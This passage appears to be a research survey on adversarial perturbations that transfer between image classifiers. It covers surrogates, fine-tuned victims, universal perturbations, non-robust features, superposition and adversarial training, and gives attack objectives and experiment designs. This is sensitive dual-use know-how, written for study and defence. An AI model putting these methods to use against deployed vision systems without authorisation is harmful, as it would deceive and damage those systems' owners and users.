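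The AlexNet columns show a white-box attack, so they do not measure transfer. The test set for colour engravings had 1,167 engravings and 233 background pictures, so a classifier that always answered "background" would score 16.6%, about the same as AlexNet at a budget of 32.

The Brain Programming columns do measure transfer, and the perturbations hardly transferred. This is weak evidence that Brain Programming is robust, because it has little in common with the surrogate and the study never attacked it directly.

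The figures also call for some caution. AlexNet's accuracy was identical at budgets of 2 and 4 for all five media in the table, which would be very unlikely if the second perturbation were really twice as large. The study has no random-noise control, which matters most at a budget of 32.

### The missing experiment

Newer tests don't show how well perturbations fitted on photographs work on paintings either. *DART* (2024) uses PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. One network trained on labelled photographs classified 89.1% of the paintings correctly. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, reduced this to 0.0%, but it attacked the network directly instead of transferring a perturbation from a surrogate.

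Studies of transfer mostly test on images other than paintings. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains its attack on ImageNet and tests it on classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, the usual victims in this field. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* adds house numbers and three collections of small photographs. There seems to be no published test on WikiArt, PACS or similar collections that separates the effect of moving from photographs to paintings from the effect of changing the victim.

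DomainNet would suit such a test, because it has hundreds of thousands of images and shows the same classes in photographs, paintings and other styles. The tester would fit one perturbation generator on ImageNet photographs, with a public ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and attack four victims of the same design:

| Victim | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Public ResNet-50 with only a new last layer | Transfer when the features stay the same |
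| The same network, fully fine-tuned on photographs | The effect of fine-tuning |
| The same network, fully fine-tuned on paintings | The effect of fine-tuning on another style |
| ResNet-50 trained on paintings from random weights | Transfer without inherited weights |

The tester would attack every victim on both photographs and paintings. Comparing the two results for one victim would show how the type of image affects the attack's success, and comparing victims on the same paintings would show how their training affects it. If victims inherit the weakness through their weights, the attack should work much better on the third victim than on the fourth.

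The tester should use only images that all four victims classify correctly without an attack, since the network trained from scratch will probably be less accurate. The controls would be random noise and a second generator, trained on paintings.

### Perturbations that survive full fine-tuning

Ban and Dong ran part of this experiment, with photographs on both sides. They fitted universal perturbations on public networks and applied them after full fine-tuning for ten other tasks, including cars, pets, food, textures and house numbers. Because early layers change least, the attack tries to make the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

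maximise the average of |f₁(x + δ)|² over ImageNet images x, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f₁(x + δ) is the first layer's output. An improved version also fits the pattern on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, to make the pattern depend less on ImageNet's typical values. The budget was 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255.

The next table shows error rates averaged over the ten tasks. The constant shift adds the full budget to every pixel value, and the standard universal pattern comes from the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

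| Pretrained network | No attack | Constant shift | Standard universal pattern | First-layer attack | With noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 13.0% | 43.9% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 13.8% | 55.2% | 71.2% | 77.8% |
| ViT-B | 12.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 94.0% | 95.3% |

A constant shift only brightens the picture, so it is a weaker control than random noise. Still, the gap is far too large for noise of this size to cause.

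The first-layer attack worked better than the standard pattern on the fine-tuned victims but worse on the public network. On ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-101 on 37.4% of images, compared with 88.1% for the standard pattern. A tester who chose between them by their success on the public network would have picked the weaker attack for the fine-tuned victims.

Ban and Dong attribute this to the similarity of the attack's gradients across images. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the standard one, so the first-layer attack pushes the pattern in much the same direction whatever the image. This may explain why it depends little on the fitting images, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the other attacks, since the strongest of them on the fine-tuned ResNet-101 networks had the lowest similarity of all.

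One network fine-tuned on STL-10 became more vulnerable to attack as fine-tuning continued. After five passes through the training data, its accuracy was 95.4% on clean images and 55.0% under attack. By the nineteenth pass, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, but its accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%.

Results varied a lot between pretrained networks. For house numbers, the improved attack caused an error rate of only 11.4% with ResNet-101. With ResNet-50 the rate was either 78.7% or 95.3%, because two of the paper's tables label the columns differently. With another ResNet-50, pretrained with the MoCo method, the average error rate over the ten tasks was 59.7%. Ban and Dong ran each experiment once. They tested each pattern at four points during the optimisation and reported the best result, but an attacker who can't see the victim's outputs couldn't tell which point was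 best.

### When the owner retrains only the last layers

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, assume an attacker who has a public encoder but neither its training data nor the victim's. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator to turn one fixed random input into a universal perturbation. The generator minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_features − 5 × |H(x′) − H(x)| + |x′ − x|

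The first part falls as the encoder's features for the perturbed image x′ move away from those for the clean image x. H keeps only an image's fine detail, so the second part rewards changes in texture. The third part keeps the perturbation small.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 14 encoders, all with the ResNet-18 design but pretrained by different methods. The main tests seem to leave the encoder unchanged and train only a classifier on top of it. Averaged over the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the success rates at a budget of 10 were:

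| Victim's task | Fitted on CIFAR-10 | Fitted on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| STL-10 | 56.7% | 64.3% |
| Traffic signs | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | 73.6% | 78.8% |

Perturbations fitted on CIFAR-10 were 5 to 8 points less effective than those fitted on ImageNet. The ImageNet perturbations worked better even against victims that classify CIFAR-10, so fitting on a varied collection, or one that matches the encoder's training data, seems to help more than fitting on the kind of images the victim classifies.

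Zhou and colleagues also fully fine-tuned encoders pretrained with a version of MoCo. They report that the attack still worked very well, but they show the results only in a graph.

In a test on STL-10 classifiers, with CIFAR-10 as the fitting images, AdvEncoder succeeded on an average of 56.3% of images across six encoders. The standard universal pattern succeeded on 45.8% and the best version of Ban and Dong's attack on 42.3%. In Ban and Dong's own results, their attack did better than the standard pattern. If the encoder stays fixed, its deeper layers are as reliable a target as the first. This may explain the difference, although the encoders and fitting images differed as well. A tester who doesn't know how the owner fine-tuned the network should therefore try attacks on both early and late layers.

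Later work extends these attacks to more tasks and larger encoders. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) disrupts an encoder's features as much as possible and measures the effect on several tasks that use them. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks the structure of transformers such as CLIP's image encoder, and reports damage to classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also aims to control the result instead of only causing errors.

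The type of fine-tuning should be tested separately, and *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) provides a suitable design. It uses 352 classifiers built from 21 families of public networks with four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. Its surrogates represent attackers who know different amounts about how the owner built the victim.

### Shared design, shared pretraining or shared training data

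A fine-tuned victim may resemble the surrogate in design, pretraining and fine-tuning data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, published in September 2026, separates the effects of these three similarities using 60 detectors of manipulated faces. Each detector combines one of six network designs (backbones), pretraining on either ImageNet or face recognition, and one of five sets of manipulated images.

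The study compares pairs of detectors that share one property with pairs that don't, while holding the other properties fixed. It uses two attacks at a budget of 8. AutoAttack optimises the perturbation for the exact image, while CW-EOT averages over small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property adds to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals:

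| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Only the family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Which property matters most depends on the attack. CW-EOT had an average transfer success rate of 19.5%, compared with 7.2% for AutoAttack, so the CW-EOT column is more relevant to a tester looking for the larger risk.

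Pretraining on the same images and task was apparently enough to improve transfer, and inherited weights were not the main cause. In 750 of the study's 870 matched comparisons for pretraining, the surrogate and victim have different backbones, so they can't have started from the same checkpoint. This suggests that an attacker targeting a painting classifier built on ImageNet weights should choose a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet, even without knowing the exact network. However, the study uses only face images, so it doesn't test a change of style, and each detector was trained only once.

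The average success rate was 64.5% when the attacker could use any surrogate with a different backbone and without the victim's complete training set. This rate counts an attack on an image as successful if any of its perturbed versions (60 or 80, depending on the victim) fools the victim, and the surrogates may share the victim's pretraining. The averages of 7.2% and 19.5% are better estimates for an attacker who picks one surrogate at random and gets one try.

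### Perturbations that protect artworks

Some artists add perturbations to their pictures to stop generative models from copying their style. In *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2024) optimise such a perturbation on a public VGG network. They maximise the change it causes in the mean and standard deviation of each channel's responses, statistics that roughly represent colour and texture. The perturbed paintings spoiled the output of five style-transfer methods that the optimisation did not use.

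Many style-transfer methods use VGG features, so this attack may work for the same reason as attacks on fine-tuned classifiers: the victim contains a public network. The result may therefore not show transfer between different systems. The perturbations can also be large. One set of examples uses a budget of 80, restricted to the detailed parts of the picture, where changes are harder to see.

Protection also has to survive any changes the copier makes to the picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested three protection tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against simple treatments such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture. People compared imitations made from treated pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones. An even split in their preferences would mean the protection had no effect. The study concludes that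 such tools are unreliable.

A newer approach changes the generative model as well as the picture. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), the model's provider uses 3,602 WikiArt images to train the image encoder to respond to protected pictures with a set pattern. This training allows a perturbation budget of only 2. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, so the study also tests whether an attacker can undo the protection using 73 paintings by Monet.

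## What transfer reveals about the features networks share

Fine-tuned victims inherit weaknesses from their pretrained weights, but perturbations also transfer between networks trained from scratch, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation. A fuller explanation has to account for several other results. The images used to fit a perturbation often matter little. Generators trained on paintings fooled photograph classifiers about as often as generators trained on ImageNet, and some universal perturbations needed no images at all. The choice of surrogate matters much more. Also, a perturbation that changes most of a victim's labels rarely produces the label the attacker chose.

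### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that perturbations change patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the image distribution. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is the average of:

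y × f(x)

Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image:

minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ)

A non-robust feature has a clearly positive usefulness but a negative robust usefulness. Suppose feature A has a usefulness of 0.3, and an attacker with a budget of 2 can lower y × f by 0.5 on every image. A's robust usefulness is then −0.2, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Feature B has a usefulness of 0.6, and the same attacker can lower its y × f by only 0.2. Its robust usefulness is 0.4, so B is robust at this budget. Ordinary training uses both features because it rewards them only for their usefulness on unperturbed images.

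Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn some of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses a shared feature misleads both. This fits the results with paintings fairly well. A surrogate trained on ImageNet has learned features that are useful for photographs, and a generator trained on paintings can still learn to reverse them. A chest X-ray network has learned features that help detect disease, which would explain why it made a weaker surrogate.

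Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain useful features by training a network on them:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class on the list.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the label now looks wrong.
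5. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

With the fixed rule, the new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, a figure quoted in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Guessing would give 10%, and a network that had learned from the visible objects would have scored even lower, because the rule gives every object the wrong label. The perturbations were small, typically changing each colour value by about 2 out of 255.

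In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels to minimise:

| g(xᵣ) − g(x) |

Here xᵣ is the adjusted image and g is the output of the last layer before the classifier in a robust network, meaning one trained to resist perturbations. The new images therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. An ordinary network trained on them had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When Ilyas and colleagues took g from an ordinary network instead, a network trained on the resulting images was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not only encode one network's weights. A network's vulnerability seems to depend partly on what its training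 images contain.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing features that other networks use. The method attacks one network, f, while keeping ten others correct. It minimises:

L(f(x + δ), t) + average of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y)

The first term falls as f moves towards the target label t. The second falls as the ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, become surer of the correct label y. All of them are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule:

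| Limit on the perturbation | Attack | Targeted success on f | Targeted success on a new network | Correct label after relabelled training | Shifted label after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per colour value | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8 per colour value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total length 2.5 | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
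| Total length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show whether the retrained network learned from the perturbations or from the visible objects. If it learned from the perturbations, it gives a dog the correct label, and if it learned from the objects, it gives the dog the next label on the list. With Nakkiran's perturbations, it learned almost entirely from the objects.

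In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial perturbations use such features. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful. This supports the view that useful features account for much of the transfer, at least between networks trained on the same data.

Ilyas and colleagues also claim in their reply, with weaker support, that networks trained with the fixed rule learn more from non-robust features than from the visible objects. Results from Nakkiran's standard attack support this when the limit is on the perturbation's total length (33.2% against 27.3%), but not when it is on the change to each colour value (23.7% against 40.4%). Most transfer experiments in this field use the second kind of limit.

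Some of the new network's accuracy may also come from robust features, since the perturbations may contain faint traces of them (Goh, 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*). When target labels are random, these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Assigning target labels by a fixed rule is a harder test because the visible objects are then evidence against the correct answer.

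Another problem is that, under the definition, a robust feature combined with a useless but fragile detail can count as useful and non-robust, although only the robust part helps predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that such combinations could not explain their relabelling results, because a network that learned only the useless detail would not classify new images correctly. Nakkiran considers the definition empty because every image distribution has non-robust features under it.

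In Nakkiran's last example, the images themselves contain no fragile pattern. A network has to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. The images have a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. After a ResNet-18 memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 reversed nearly all its answers on new images. When Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

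*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that don't directly use non-robust features, and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. If that is right, they should seldom transfer to a network with other weights. A perturbation that fails to transfer may therefore rely on a bug in the surrogate, while the surrogate and the victim still share features that another attack could exploit.

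### Whether the features are useful outside supervised training

Most of the networks in these experiments learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. (Their first author is not the Li of the transfer benchmark.) They considered three methods that need no labels:

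- contrastive learning, which matches different views of an image
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise

Non-robust features were far less useful under these methods than under supervised training, while robust and natural features stayed useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that encoders trained without labels on robust features were largely non-robust against AutoAttack. Removing non-robust features from the data is therefore not enough to make every kind of network robust.

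Xu and colleagues fitted perturbations on CLIP that fooled ImageNet classifiers about as well as the best ones fitted on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. This suggests that the shortcuts are not strictly specific to one training method. But CLIP is an imperfect test because its training, though contrastive, uses captions, which often name the object much as a label does. Surrogates trained without labels or captions, such as DINO and MAE, would be a better test, but the attack that combines those two had mixed results that don't settle the question.

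### Universal perturbations as features

Ilyas and colleagues studied perturbations made for individual images. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted targeted universal perturbations on proxy photographs, compared these with universal ones. They gave a network the clean image, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They then measured how closely the logits for the sum follow the logits for each part, using the Pearson correlation:

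r = Σ (aₖ − ā)(cₖ − c̄) / √( Σ (aₖ − ā)² × Σ (cₖ − c̄)² )

Here aₖ is the logit of class k for one part, cₖ is the logit of the same class for the sum, and ā and c̄ are the averages over all classes. A value of 1 means the two sets of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a network has four classes. Its logits are (4, 0, −2, −2) for the image, (−2, 0, 4, −2) for the perturbation alone and (−1, 0, 4, −3) for their sum. The logits for the sum have a correlation of −0.24 with those for the image and 0.96 with those for the perturbation, so the network responds to the sum almost as it does to the perturbation alone.

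To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues summed 1,000 random pairs of photographs and classified the results with VGG-19. For 445 pairs, the sum got the same label as one of the photographs, and 96% of the time this was the photograph with the higher correlation. For the other 555, the sum got a label that matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together (0.63 and 0.33 on average, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the first group). The correlation predicts the label well when one part dominates, but not for every mixture.

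They then applied it to one photograph with different additions:

| Addition | Which part the response follows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 | The photograph (r = 0.91) |
| Targeted universal perturbation | The perturbation; the correlation with the photograph is close to 0 |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | The perturbation, but less strongly |
| Perturbation made for this photograph | The photograph, although the label changes |

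Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the photograph acts as noise. This would explain why the choice of fitting images matters so little, and the same conclusion may also apply to generators that add nearly the same pattern to every image. A perturbation made for one image, by contrast, has little effect on its own and seems to form features only in combination with that image. The relabelling experiment is compatible with this, because the new network was trained on perturbed images rather than on perturbations alone.

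The correlation also helps to explain the differences between surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared "sea lion" patterns made on different networks, apparently by giving the victim both its own pattern and the surrogate's and correlating the logits. Here are six of the 20 pairs:

| Surrogate | Victim | Correlation | Untargeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 0.55 | 83.4% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 0.48 | 83.0% |
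| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 0.36 | 55.1% |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 0.09 | 54.8% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | −0.05 | 47.0% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | −0.11 | 36.7% |

The correlation between these two columns is about 0.86 across all 20 pairs and 0.77 without the two VGG pairs, so networks that respond alike to a pattern are more likely to be fooled by it. But AlexNet's pattern disrupted GoogLeNet on more than half the images, even though GoogLeNet responded to it very differently from its own "sea lion" pattern. Some of this disruption is probably real transfer, even after subtracting the errors GoogLeNet makes without an attack. A pattern can apparently stop a victim network from recognizing the object without making the network predict the intended class, which would explain why untargeted attacks transfer so much better than targeted ones.

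### Texture, fine detail and early layers

Perhaps networks share only simple features, such as edges and textures, which occur in both photographs and paintings. Several earlier results support this. Perturbations that excite the first layer remained effective after full fine-tuning, and attacks on early or middle layers transferred best to unknown tasks. X-rays, which have little texture, worked poorly as images for fitting perturbations.

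But simple features alone probably don't explain transfer, because the choice of surrogate would then matter much less than it does. Between networks trained on ImageNet, attacks on the last stage of ResNet-152 worked better than attacks on earlier stages, so these networks must share more than edges. Even edge filters are not universal, since an AlexNet trained only on paintings had hardly any. The depth of the shared features probably depends on how similar the networks' tasks are.

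*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* provides some evidence about the role of the finest textures. Naseer and colleagues slightly blurred the generator's output before forcing it back into the budget. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, paintings as the fitting images and a budget of 16, success rates on three other ordinary networks were 98.9–99.8% without blurring and 93.6–98.5% with it. The finest detail therefore seems to help, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it. The test is imperfect because enforcing the budget after blurring can restore sharp edges.

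### Features that share directions

The explanations so far treat features as if a network stored each one separately. Under the superposition hypothesis, the features overlap instead. Stevinson and colleagues write the strength with which a network detects feature j as:

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Here aⱼ is the true strength of the feature and vⱼ is the direction that represents it. The second term is interference from other features. It is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible in a network with more features than dimensions.

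Suppose a network represents four features in two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, and so do features 3 and 4, at right angles to the first pair. If an image contains feature 1 at strength 1 and the attacker adds feature 2 at strength 0.4, the network detects feature 1 at strength 0.6, although the attacker hasn't changed feature 1 itself.

Suppose a second network pairs feature 1 with 3 and feature 2 with 4. Features 1 and 2 are at right angles there, so the same attack leaves feature 1 at full strength and doesn't transfer. If a third network has the first network's arrangement rotated by 30 degrees, the angles between its features are the same and the attack works fully. This is consistent with the argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that a rotation stops an attack from transferring, because that argument concerns changes to internal activations and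 this attacker changes the input.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks whose inputs contained evidence for seven classes. The networks compressed this evidence into two dimensions, then predicted the class with the most evidence. Transfer was 5% when the evidence for different classes appeared independently and 33% when classes appeared in fixed pairs. It rose to 98% when each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a ring, which left few ways to arrange the classes in two dimensions. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

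This gives a reason why networks with similar training data should share weaknesses even if they share no images, since the weaknesses would depend on which features tend to occur together. It could also explain why an attacker does not need the victim's photographs, because the interference is in the surrogate's weights and the images used to fit the perturbation only help to find it.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier. They used the final weights to predict how an attack that turns one class into another would affect the logits of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The narrowest network classified 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the widest. On CIFAR-100,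 the correlation was 0.34 with 100 dimensions, so some of the effect remained without a narrow layer.

Ordinary training settings can also crowd the features together. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks trained from different random weights had similar interference patterns, as the explanation requires, but the main experiments on image classifiers did not test whether attacks transferred between such networks. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is the only cause.

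Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how rarely each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. Making networks more robust by training them on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs also reduced superposition, and their features interfered about half as much.

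There is no direct way to measure superposition in ResNet-18, a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the layers of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. In the last stage, images perturbed in many small steps activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Attacks that work by changing many interfering features at once would produce this increase, but so could activations that are stronger for some other reason. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed, and they did not measure transfer.

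Superposition and non-robust features may be compatible explanations, since a feature may be fragile because others interfere with it. According to Gorton and Lewis, networks can learn from relabelled perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

### Robust networks as a test case

Adversarial training trains a network to classify perturbed images correctly. If perturbations exploit features that ordinary networks share, a network trained this way should depend less on those features and resist perturbations made using ordinary networks.

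Naseer and colleagues trained generators on Inception-v3, an ordinary network, and used them to attack both kinds of victim. Both victims have the Inception-ResNet-v2 design. The next table shows success rates on 1,000 photographs at a budget of 16.

| Fitting images | Ordinary victim | Ordinary victim, with blurring | Adversarially trained victim | Adversarially trained victim, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
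| Paintings | 99.8% | 97.6% | 64.8% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet | 97.5% | 90.5% | 36.4% | 68.9% |
| Comics | 99.8% | 93.4% | 23.3% | – |

(The paper gives 42.8% for the missing value, but its results for comics with blurring on all three adversarially trained victims are identical to those of a different attack in the same table. This looks like a copying error.)

Blurring weakened the attack on the ordinary victim but strengthened it on the adversarially trained one. Training the generator for longer had the opposite effect on each. Its patterns were smooth early in training and later became more detailed and locally strong. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network rely on different features.

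The choice of fitting images mattered much more for the adversarially trained victim than for ordinary ones. Perturbations fitted on paintings beat those fitted on ImageNet by 28 points without blurring but by only 7 points with it, so most of the gap probably came from fine detail in the perturbations. All three image collections reached at least 97% on ordinary victims, so a tester who compared them only on those victims would miss this difference.

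A narrower explanation for these results is that the adversarially trained victims, which were trained on perturbations made on other ordinary networks, may have learned to resist that kind of pattern without changing most of their features. Naseer and colleagues suggest that a generator trained for longer moves towards perturbations of a kind the victim was trained on. They also stopped training the generator early to get the best result against these victims, which an attacker without access to the victim couldn't do in the same way.

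*Defense That Attacks* reverses the roles by also using robust networks as surrogates. It compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small networks as surrogates and eight larger networks as victims, and averages the victims' accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Lower numbers mean better transfer:

| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
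| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates worked better against both kinds of victim, by 35 points on robust victims but only 6 on ordinary ones. Comparing surrogates against the same kind of victim is safer than comparing the two kinds of victim, because robust networks are less accurate to begin with. Most of the larger robust networks in the study classify between 59% and 69% of clean images correctly, so the fall to 13.2% probably started from a lower level than the fall to 26.6%.

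The result is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account because a network that is robust at a small budget can still depend on features that are fragile at a larger one. The study's robust networks were trained with a budget of 2, but its attacks used a budget of 16. Feature B in the earlier example lost 0.2 of its usefulness at a budget of 2. If the loss grows in proportion to the budget, it would be 1.6 at a budget of 16, and the feature would point to the wrong class. With a robust surrogate, the attacker has to reverse features like B, which ordinary and robust victims both use. If the surrogate is ordinary, the attacker can instead reverse features like A, which are easier to reverse but which robust victims largely ignore.

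The study offers a related explanation, that robust networks share features meaningful to people. It supports this with integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel by adding up the network's gradients as the image brightens from black. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few examples like this can't show that such features cause the transfer. It could also come from the reduced interference between features that Gorton and Lewis found in robust networks.

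Ordinary surrogates also did well against larger versions of themselves, for example when DenseNet-121 was used to attack DenseNet-201. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture family may therefore gain little from a robust surrogate. But someone testing a robust victim should use a robust surrogate, because ordinary ones could make the victim look much safer than it is.

### Shared weaknesses without shared concepts

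Successful transfer shows that the same change to the pixels disrupts two networks, but not that the networks, or people, recognise the same concept in it. Huang and colleagues' building-like patterns became clearer to people as the pool of surrogates grew and the attack became more successful. Yet CLIP encoders match these patterns with unrelated things such as cheese, which contradicts what their appearance might suggest, that the networks share a concept of buildings.

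Targeted transfer is better evidence of a shared concept, because both networks have to associate the perturbation with the same class. It was common between Nakkiran's ResNet-18 networks but very rare between different ImageNet architectures. Even a high rate doesn't show where the similarity comes from, since shared training images, a similar architecture or inherited weights can all produce it. The study of deepfake detectors measured a separate effect for each kind of similarity. A failure to transfer doesn't show that networks lack shared features, either. Nakkiran's networks shared enough features for the standard attack to transfer in 52% of cases, but choosing the perturbation differently reduced this to under 1%.

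A version of the relabelling experiment could test more directly whether networks trained on paintings and photographs share features. It needs classes that occur in both styles, as in DomainNet:

1. Train a network from random weights on paintings only.
2. Perturb other paintings towards chosen classes by the fixed rule, and label them with those classes.
3. Train a second network from random weights on the relabelled paintings.
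4. Test it on unperturbed photographs with their correct labels.

If the second network does clearly better than chance, the perturbations must contain features that also help to classify photographs, and neither network can have learned them from photographs. The experimenter should also test the second network on clean paintings, because a poor result on photographs would mean little if the network failed on paintings too. The experiment should then be repeated with random noise in place of the perturbations. None of the studies above included this experiment, since Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran trained and tested on the same kind of image.

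## What reduces the risk: robust training, filtering and secrecy

The owner of a network can train it to depend less on fragile features, filter incoming images, or hide details that would help an attacker choose a surrogate. Most tests of robust training give the attacker the victim's weights. An attacker without the victim's data usually lacks the weights too and has to rely on transfer, so the protection measured in these tests is roughly a minimum.

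### Adversarial training

Instead of the ordinary average loss on the training images, adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

minimise over the weights θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, an inner loop holds the weights fixed and takes several gradient steps to find a harmful perturbation δ. An outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten inner steps, training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). The variant in *Defense That Attacks* needs less computation because it uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights.

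The average covers only the training images, so the objective does not ensure robustness on other kinds of image. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much robustness carries over in 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They attacked each model directly, on images like its training data and on shifted ones. For ImageNet, the shifted images included new photographs, unusual viewpoints, artistic renditions and pictures with added noise, blur or fog. Accuracy under attack was on average 27 percentage points lower on these than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

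These are the results for the most robust ImageNet model, a large Swin transformer, at a budget of 4:

| | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 78.9% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| Share of correct answers that survive the attack | 76% | 51% |

The last row shows that the model does not merely recognise fewer shifted images. The ones it does recognise are also easier to attack.

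For CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under attack fell by 18 points on average across all the distribution shifts, but by 38 points on artistic renditions of the same classes.

Robustness on shifted images rises roughly linearly with robustness on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues extended this line to a model with perfect robustness on ImageNet and predicted only 43% robustness on shifted images. This is a long extrapolation, since the best real model reaches 60% on ImageNet, but it suggests that more of the same training won't close the gap. Methods designed only for shifted images don't help either. One of them classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack but only 0.5% under attack.

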